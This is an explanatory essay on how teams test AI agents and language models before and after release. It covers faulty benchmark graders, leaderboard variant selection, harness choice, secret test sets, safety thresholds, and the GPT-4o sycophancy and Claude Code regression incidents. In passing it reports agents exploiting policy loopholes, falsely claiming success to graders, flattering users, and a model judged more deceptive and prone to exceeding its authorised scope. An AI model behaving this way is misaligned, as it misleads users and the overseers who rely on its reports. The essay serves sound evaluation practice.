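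An airline testing its own agent has a stronger case for failing it if it uses the loophole, provided the airline would also stop a human employee from doing so. But the original test is still a bad one, because it passes both an agent that respects the airline's purpose and one that never saw the loophole. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy said its aim was to prevent any route to a change. The airline could therefore keep two test cases. In one, the policy rules out every workaround, and an agent that uses one fails. In the other, the policy openly allows an upgrade followed by a change, and an agent that refuses fails.

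The benchmark's faults made a large difference to the scores. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. On a corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections covered several faults besides the loophole, so the 10-point gap between the models doesn't measure the effect of the loophole alone. Anthropic wrote the corrections for a test of its own models, but other researchers had also found many errors in the original τ-bench. According to the Princeton leaderboard's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of its 50 airline tasks have known faults, including answer keys that contradict the airline's policy.

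### Testing the grader first

A team can find many of these errors before it tests a candidate. One basic check is to write a reference solution for each case, an output that should pass every grader. If it doesn't pass, either the case or a grader is broken. This check can miss overly strict tests. Every SWE-bench problem comes with a human fix that passes its tests, but OpenAI still found tests that rejected other good fixes. A second solution by someone who hasn't seen the first is more likely to reveal such tests.

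The team should also write some bad solutions and confirm that they fail. For the refund agent, these could include an empty reply, a false claim that the refund has gone through, and a refund for only one of two returned items. The empty reply matters because outcome checks can pass an agent that does nothing. If the agent should decline a refund, the payment records look the same whether it explained the policy or never answered. The CORE-Bench maintainers mention that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes.

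Checking outcomes is still better than trusting the agent's account. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, checks a shop's internal records for an order instead of accepting a confirmation page. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes the test's author didn't consider. Safety steps such as the refund agent's identity check are an exception, because the payment records can be correct even if the agent skips one.

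Automated audits can help with larger suites. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses language models and fixed checks to compare the parts of a task's definition and find contradictions before any agent runs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes an auditing agent that can also run code and inspect the test environment. Its developers applied it to 168 benchmarks. People should still review the reports, because the tools rely on models that can be wrong.

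Impossible tasks help to detect cheating. The data-entry setting with an empty file is one example, because an agent can't honestly summarise a missing article. The shop could ask its agent to refund an order that doesn't exist, and pass the agent only if it says the order doesn't exist. If the agent claims success, it has made something up. By the rule of three, thirty such cases without a false claim would still be consistent with a false-claim rate of up to about 10%. But some tasks are impossible by accident. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the most common reason is a broken task.

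People also need to read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did. In the refund comparison, they should start with the 44 conversations in which only one version passed, because these decided the result. If five of the candidate's 30 wins were wrong passes, it would have 25 wins and 14 losses. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that favourable to the candidate about 5.4% of the time, so the candidate would no longer meet the improvement condition. The people reading the transcripts should judge each conversation without knowing which version produced it. They should also sample the cases where both versions passed, because an agent may have been fooling the grader since before the last release.

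## Who holds the test and who sets the bar

The team can get a weak candidate through the gate even if the people reading the refund transcripts correctly find that every case is fair and every verdict is right. It can run eight variants and submit whichever scored best, or give the candidate a longer time limit than the incumbent had. It can split the results into five customer groups and report only the group that improved. With five independent groups and no real change, at least one will show a gain at the 5% level about 23% of the time. The team can also move the threshold after looking at the results.

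Every team has to pick a variant, a setup, a way of reporting and a threshold. These choices can be made honestly, so they are harder to forbid than copying from an answer key. A team can protect itself by making them before it sees any results, or by leaving them to someone who doesn't benefit if the system passes.

### Choosing which version to submit

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the chance that model A beats model B from the gap between their scores. On the usual scale that chance is

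1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of battles. Visitors keep bringing new requests, and they are also the graders, so a developer has no fixed answer key to copy.

Developers could still choose what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants in private and published only the score of the one they chose. In a three-month period shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

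To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

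LMArena's operators disputed much of the paper. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the site had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test variants if there was capacity. It also objects that the paper's simulation, in which private testing could raise the best score by 100 points or more, depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ. The simulation is weak evidence, since the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

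LMArena replies that the identical copies' error margins overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, since two equal models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. But a company that keeps the better score is selecting for that noise. The margins of roughly 21 points either way imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 24 points too high. Margins that wide correspond to roughly 1,000 votes per copy. With 3,000 votes, the inflation would fall to about 14 points, which isn't far from LMArena's figure of 11, so the two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than their language suggests.

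LMArena's better argument is that variants do differ, and that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That argument holds if the company then releases the model that won. In April 2025 it emerged that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

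The argument also assumes that a model that wins votes on the Arena is better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. Still, private testing gives companies more of this data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's requests with one variant running and 19.4% with three.

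Arena has since changed its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To get a listed score for an early release, a company must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

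Arena did not adopt their first recommendation, to publish every score. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. The new votes remove most of the luck from the winner's score, but readers still can't see how many variants lost, and a variant tuned to the tastes of Arena's visitors keeps its advantage with new voters. The refund team can avoid both problems more easily than a public leaderboard can, by choosing among its variants on the open set, sending only one to the hidden set, and logging every run, including abandoned ones.

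### Choosing the setup

A developer can also choose a harness that suits its model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to decide what to carry forward in notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the conversation when it grows long.

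| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, though at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both, the gap was about 36 points. The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 versus $26,000 for maximum effort.

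Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, and that the site had itself published the comparison without saying so. On the Standard harness, Astra led by about 55 points, which is still a huge improvement, but the mixed comparison added another 37. A gate requiring a gain of 60 points would have passed or failed the same model depending on which number the developer submitted.

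OpenAI had a reasonable case for its own setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The two settings were retained reasoning and condensed conversations. If customers will use a model with those settings, a test without them understates the performance they will get.

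ARC Prize says one harness compares models under the same conditions, and the other measures how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both, with labels.

A product team may need both answers too. Suppose the refund shop's incumbent model scores 65% in the old harness and the candidate scores 73% in a new one. If the incumbent scores 71% in the new harness, the harness accounts for 6 of the 8 points and the candidate for the other 2. The shop might then keep the incumbent and change only the harness. A single comparison of 65% with 73% would not separate the two effects. If the shop can run only one comparison, it should at least name the setup for both versions before the first run.

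### Giving the test to an outsider

Many ways of gaming a test get harder when an outsider holds the test and runs it. ARC Prize runs its own evaluations on environments it doesn't publish. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does something similar with AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Developers get practice prompts, and a separate hidden set determines the official grade.

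Holding the test does not keep it completely secret, because most leading models run on their developers' computers and the evaluator has to send each question there. ARC Prize calls the set it used for Astra "Semi-Private". Unless the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, secrecy after the first test depends partly on the developer not keeping or studying the questions.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a more basic custody problem because OpenAI, whose o3 model was tested on it, had access to many of the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would see only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who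 wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it, and got that permission only around the time OpenAI announced o3. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used o3's FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, in its marketing.

Epoch defended itself by saying that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and said in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that this agreement was verbal. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the held-out set didn't settle the matter, because OpenAI would still own and see the set's problem statements. A company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them, or choose training material on the same topics. This doesn't show that OpenAI did either, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word, which a held-out set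 is supposed to make unnecessary.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate cheating. Suppose a model solves about 25% of the problems, and Epoch compares its score on 250 problems that OpenAI can see in full with its score on the 50 held-out ones. The gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An unfair advantage of 8 points would usually go undetected.

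### Checking a test that nobody may read

Secrecy also prevents the public from finding mistakes in test questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Companies had been citing scores on this benchmark since 2024.

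Customers of a secret test can't inspect it, and a critic who suspects a fault can't demonstrate it. Still, publishing everything wouldn't necessarily have caught the errors sooner. Developers used SWE-bench Verified heavily before OpenAI reported its faults, even though anyone could read its tasks.

Evaluators have a few ways to let the public check some of this without giving away the test.

The simplest option is to publish a sample. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public, which shows readers the format and difficulty but little about the rest of the problems. Even if those 12 were a random sample and all of them were sound, up to 22% of all the problems could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

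A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check whether the evaluator changed the questions or the answer key after seeing the results. Before the test, the evaluator joins each question and its answer to a long random string and runs the combination through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The evaluator then publishes the fingerprints. Nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the question, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. When the evaluator later reveals a question, its answer and the random string, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nothing has changed. Without the random string, an outsider could guess short answers and check each guess against the fingerprint. A commitment takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show whether the question was any good or who had already seen it.

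The third option is to retire the whole set after a fixed period and publish it. Critics can then examine every question behind past scores and use commitments to confirm that these are the original questions. This is the most complete check, but it comes late, and the set can't be used again. A FrontierMath problem can take an expert days to solve, so replacing hundreds of them is expensive. A support team can replace its set more cheaply, but it would have to remove customers' personal details before showing old conversations to outsiders.

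### Fixing the threshold before the results

The refund gate's retention threshold is 57 of 60 cases. A candidate that passes all three trials on 90% of such cases has an expected score of 54 and about a 14% chance of reaching 57. If the team would accept 55 after seeing the result, the candidate's chance of passing rises to about 44%.

To prevent this, the team should write down the number 57 before the run, along with the exact version, the setup, the number of trials, the results that count and the person who may overrule the verdict. Otherwise it could leave the number alone and change one of the others. Overruling the verdict will sometimes be right, for example when a retention case turns out to contradict the refund policy. The team should then log the decision as an exception, with a reason, and leave the threshold alone until the next candidate.

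Companies that build the most capable models have release policies with thresholds for danger as well as quality. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one can be released only with stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as Astra approached that level. Rewriting a rule as a candidate nears it is normally a warning sign, but at least one change made things harder for OpenAI, since its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

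Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, and the announcement came a day before the company's developer conference. A company is unlikely to give up a launch at that moment for show, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's internal gate can stop a release.

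It is weaker evidence of a threshold fixed in advance. The report didn't name the two evaluations, and Jain said safety decisions involve a trade-off. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model missed a written limit or managers judged the results too poor, and they can't predict what would happen to a model that did slightly better.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the opposite problem. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version is public. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the rewrite dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this condition is that one company's pause does little good if a less careful rival releases a similar model anyway.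 But the condition makes the verdict depend on competitors' progress as well as on the candidate model. The same model with the same test results could lead to a pause one month but not the next because a competitor had caught up, and Anthropic itself would judge how large its lead was.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic considered its safeguards solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By September, Anthropic's leaders were urging the industry to slow down. It is hard to compare a public policy that gets relaxed with a private standard that is kept, and one release decision is a small sample. To predict whether a bad candidate would be stopped, I would give more weight to a decision that required a sacrifice than to the policy text, but only the text is useful for checking the company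 afterwards.

### Outside evaluators and audits

An outsider with access to the company could check facts that the policy and the press release leave out, such as how many versions the company tested and whether it changed the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Both are pledges, and it is too early to judge what access the evaluators will get.

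Audits have even less legal backing in the United States. On 29 September, six technology companies voluntarily signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, but the Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police". California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire one.

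An evaluator's terms of access will matter more than whether it is called an auditor. If the company supplies one version and chooses the setup, the evaluator can certify only that version in that setup. The evaluator needs the log of every run to catch selective submission, and it has to compare the fingerprints of the tested and released versions to catch a substituted model. It also needs the right to publish unwelcome results without asking permission, which Epoch had to get even to name its sponsor.

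## Two releases that passed their gates and failed in use

An auditor with full access can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and kept to its thresholds. A bad version can still get through if those tests don't cover what goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of such a release. Companies have reasons to play down their own mistakes, but outside reporting fills some of the gaps in these accounts.

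### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million at the time.

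The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets instead of live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. The results generally looked good.
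- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some of them said that it felt slightly off.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

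The A/B test was a poor substitute because it partly reused the training signal. OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as evidence that the model was better, but users may give a thumbs-up to flattery as well as to good advice.

OpenAI went ahead because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considers letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers the biggest mistake of the episode. How bad a mistake it was depends on how specific the testers' warning was, because a vague sense that something is off is hard to act on. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up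 a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the testers named the problem, OpenAI could have held the release while someone wrote a few dozen prompts containing bad business plans and checked how often the model praised them.

Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

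OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is an indirect measure or testers' impressions. Testers' doubts therefore carry more weight than they did in April, but the new rule doesn't specify how serious a doubt must be, so managers still have to judge each case.

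### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A year later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In effect | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests found slightly lower quality and much shorter waits |
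| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use found no problem |
| Prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of testing found no regressions |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests did show a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices saying so, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting after users said they would rather have better answers by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

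The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, to make an idle session cheaper to resume, but the software deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

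The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but such sessions were normal for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 old sessions open when he wrote. He is only one heavy user, but the team could have checked its usage records to see how common these sessions were.

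Many of Anthropic's staff were also using a different build of Claude Code for trying out new features. An unrelated experiment on internal servers and a change in how the program displayed reasoning both made the bug harder to reproduce. The display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version, so giving everyone that version would not have been enough. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

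Anthropic added the length limit to offset the wordiness of a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

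Anthropic doesn't specify whether that means 3 percentage points or 3% of the earlier score, or how many tasks were involved. A suite with fewer than several hundred cases can easily miss a 3-point drop, as the earlier power calculation showed. A drop in one of many evaluations could also be due to chance, though seeing the same drop in two models makes that less likely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* still overstates the result by calling it a 3% drop in quality, since Anthropic reported it for only one evaluation.

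Users were again the first to notice. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but found them hard to tell apart from the usual complaints, partly because the changes affected different people at different times. Stella Laurenzo, who works at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude was increasingly editing code before researching the problem. Her findings only partly fit the three causes, because she dated the decline to the start of the year, two months before the first change, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. The article, from mid-April, quotes no admission of a bug. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, was still attributing the differences mainly to product choices, although Anthropic had fixed the caching bug days earlier.

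Anthropic now plans to run a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the public build. It will also release changes that might lower quality gradually, with waiting periods.

### Four kinds of miss

The two cases include four different kinds of miss, and each needs a different repair.

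| Kind of miss | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour not measured | No release test covered sycophancy | Write a test for it |
| Measured too coarsely | OpenAI's A/B test recorded that users approved, but not why | Separate the qualities that the score mixes, or add cases if there are too few |
| Measured in the wrong conditions | Anthropic's tests of the caching change didn't reproduce the bug in resumed sessions | Test the public build in the states that users put it in |
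| Seen and overruled | OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic accepted a measured loss of quality | Decide beforehand who can hold a release and how large a loss is acceptable |

Running more tests of the same kind helps only when the problem is that there were too few cases. Ten thousand fresh Claude Code sessions would not have exposed a bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

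The length limit is harder to classify. If the broader suite tested skills that the original one left out, the drop was in something Anthropic hadn't measured. If it tested the same skills with more cases, the original suite was too coarse to detect the drop. A team can check whether the original suite has any cases where a word limit could plausibly hurt performance. If it has none, running it more times won't reveal the drop.

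Overruled warnings look more reliable in hindsight than they are, because companies publish postmortems when the testers were right and rarely when a release that seemed slightly off to them turned out fine. OpenAI's case is therefore good evidence for letting testers hold a release while someone investigates, but weaker evidence for letting them reject it on their impressions alone.

### A gate that continues after release

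Some faults appear only in real use, and Google's reliability engineers assume that every new release may contain one (Hilton, 2017, *Reliable releases and rollbacks*). A team can therefore extend the gate into the release in three ways.

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users for a limited time and compares it with the version everyone else is using. Google's *Canarying Releases* traces the name to the canaries miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Google Cloud's *Sequence the rollout of cluster upgrades* defines a soak period as a wait between finishing one stage of the release and starting the next. A rollback returns users to an earlier version that worked. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends triggering rollbacks automatically, on conditions the team sets in advance.

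In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point. Sending it so little traffic protects most users, but it also makes the fault easy to overlook unless the team tracks each version separately. Google also warns against comparing the new version with last week's results, because traffic changes from day to day for reasons unrelated to the release.

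A canary reduces harm mainly when a fault takes time to notice and reverse. Suppose the refund shop has 1,000 conversations a day and gives 5% of them to a candidate that pays the wrong person in 1% of conversations. If complaints take two days to arrive, the canary would make about one wrong payment in that time, while a full release would make about 20. The canary also has a 37% chance of making no wrong payments, and then the shop would learn nothing from the two days. If the shop can recognise the fault only after a certain number of conversations, the canary takes 20 times as long to reach that number and harms about as many customers.

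Canary releases work best at catching faults that are common and show up quickly in the chosen measures. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation service Waze expects canary releases to prevent about a quarter of its incidents. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a canary too, but its results favoured the release because flattery raised the scores it recorded.

A later change can also make a fault worse after the canary has ended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that got past benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups. One bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. More than three weeks later, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that share to 16% in the worst hour.

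Soak periods help with faults that need time to develop. A half-hour canary can't include a session that has been idle for an hour, so it couldn't have exposed the Claude Code caching bug. Even a week might not have been enough if the team watched only the average. Suppose one session in ten is resumed, and the bug lowers success in those sessions from 80% to 60%. Overall success then falls by 2 points, and a comparison of two equal groups needs about 5,100 sessions in each for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the team thinks to compare resumed sessions separately, it needs only 62 of them per group, or about 620 sessions of all kinds.

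OpenAI rolled the model out to all users in about a day and recognised the problem two days later. A soak period of several days might have spared most users, though the people in the A/B test had already used the model without raising an alarm.

A rollback shortens the harm once someone has noticed it, though it doesn't help anyone notice. It can therefore be justified by weaker evidence than a release. In 2025, Anthropic reversed a change for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not been able to reproduce the suspected bug on that model.

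However, the earlier version may have the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late March update that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a gate compares a candidate only with a flawed version like this, it can pass a candidate that has the same flaw. A rollback also can't recover a refund sent to the wrong person or undo a decision someone made on ChatGPT's advice.

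A canary release tries an unproven version on real people, because it is meant to catch faults that testing missed. Five per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been about 25 million people. A company can start with its own staff and then volunteers, who at least know that the version is new, but neither group uses the product quite as the public does. To guard against harm that nobody can reverse, the shop should keep the refund limit in its payment software during the canary too. Rolling back a release doesn't change the gate that let the fault through, so the same fault can pass again unless the team turns the failure into a test case.

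## Turning a production failure into a test case

Suppose the refund shop's accountant checks a month of refunds against the order records and finds 14 that were made more than 30 days after delivery, when the shop no longer accepts returns. On 7 May, for example, a customer asked for a refund on a lamp that she said had "only arrived last week". The order record showed that it had arrived on 21 March, 47 days earlier. The agent verified her identity, looked up the order, read the policy and refunded 64 dollars.

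### Finding failures

Nobody complained about these refunds, because customers rarely report money they weren't owed. Anthropic advises teams to start with the bug tracker and the support queue, and to turn the failures that hurt users most into test cases first. It also warns that user feedback is sparse and self-selected. For the refund shop, a suite built from complaints would contain many refunds that the agent wrongly declined and hardly any that it wrongly paid.

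Anthropic also recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. That helps with common faults, but if one conversation in 200 ends in a late refund, a sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including such a conversation. The accountant's query covers every conversation, but it finds only the kind of failure someone thought to look for.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that developers inspect an agent's steps while debugging but rarely turn those checks into automated tests, partly because the tools that display the steps are separate from the test suite. In its course material, Anthropic makes the team that owned the incident responsible for writing the test, and suggests measuring how long each incident takes to become a permanent test.

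### Grouping by cause

The 14 late refunds have different causes. Suppose that in eight of them the agent believed the customer's date instead of the record. In four it confused the day and the month. In the other two an employee had promised an exception, so the agent was right to pay. Suppose the agent also once refunded a coat's full price because the customer said she had paid it, when the record showed a discount. That refund wasn't late, but it belongs with the eight because the agent again trusted the customer over the record.

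*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts agent failures this way automatically. It split 264 failures that a conventional scheme labelled "incomplete" into 163 groups. Agents that planned an action but didn't take it went into different groups from agents that stopped before saving a file. But the number of groups depends heavily on the settings. Without one constraint on how similar a group's members must be, the system sorted all 961 failures in that comparison into 23 groups. A practical rule for the shop is to group two failures together if the same repair should fix both.

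A failure may become visible only after the step that caused it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that logs each broken rule in a transcript and then uses a language model to look for the earliest error the agent could not recover from. In the lamp example, the visible error is the payment, but the agent went wrong several steps earlier, when it recorded the delivery date as last week.

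### Reproducing a rare failure

The team reruns the conversation with the same agent, and this time it declines the refund. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives several reasons why reruns differ. A model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, tools read records that have since changed, and retries alter the number of steps. The lamp's order now shows a completed refund, for example, so the team has to restore the records and the clock to 7 May. The Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity also depended on more than the text of the conversation.

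Even with everything restored, the agent might make this mistake in only 5% of trials, so an unchanged agent would pass a single rerun 95% of the time. If a developer edits the instructions and reruns the conversation once, a pass makes the agent appear fixed but is almost no evidence that the edit worked. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of trials needed to be likely to see the failure.

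| Failure rate | Chance that one rerun passes | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 6 |
| 20% | 80% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

It takes about 60 trials to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. If the repaired system then passes 60 trials, that is fair evidence that the rate has fallen below 5%, but a repair that only halved the rate would still pass all 60 about 22% of the time. The team usually doesn't know the original rate either. If it saw three failures in 60 trials before the repair and none in 60 afterwards, a split that favourable would occur about 12% of the time even if the repair had no effect. Five failures in 100 trials before and none in 100 afterwards would be reasonably convincing, because a split that favourable would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

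Making the failure more frequent is often cheaper than running more trials. Suppose the team's reruns used a language model to play the customer, and that model gave a false delivery date in one run in eight. The agent believed the false date in 40% of those runs, so the overall failure rate was 5%. If the team fixes the customer's message so that it always contains the false date, six trials are enough for about a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

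Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay some steps from the record and run the others live with new code. In one of their six example incidents, an agent pays a refund based on the order number instead of the price. The test replays the model's recorded request and runs the refund tool live. It fails if the tool pays the refund, as the old one does, and passes if a repaired tool with a cap refuses. The method gave the right verdicts on all six incidents, including after harmless edits. Replaying every step from the record made the test fail each time, even after the repair, because the new code never ran.

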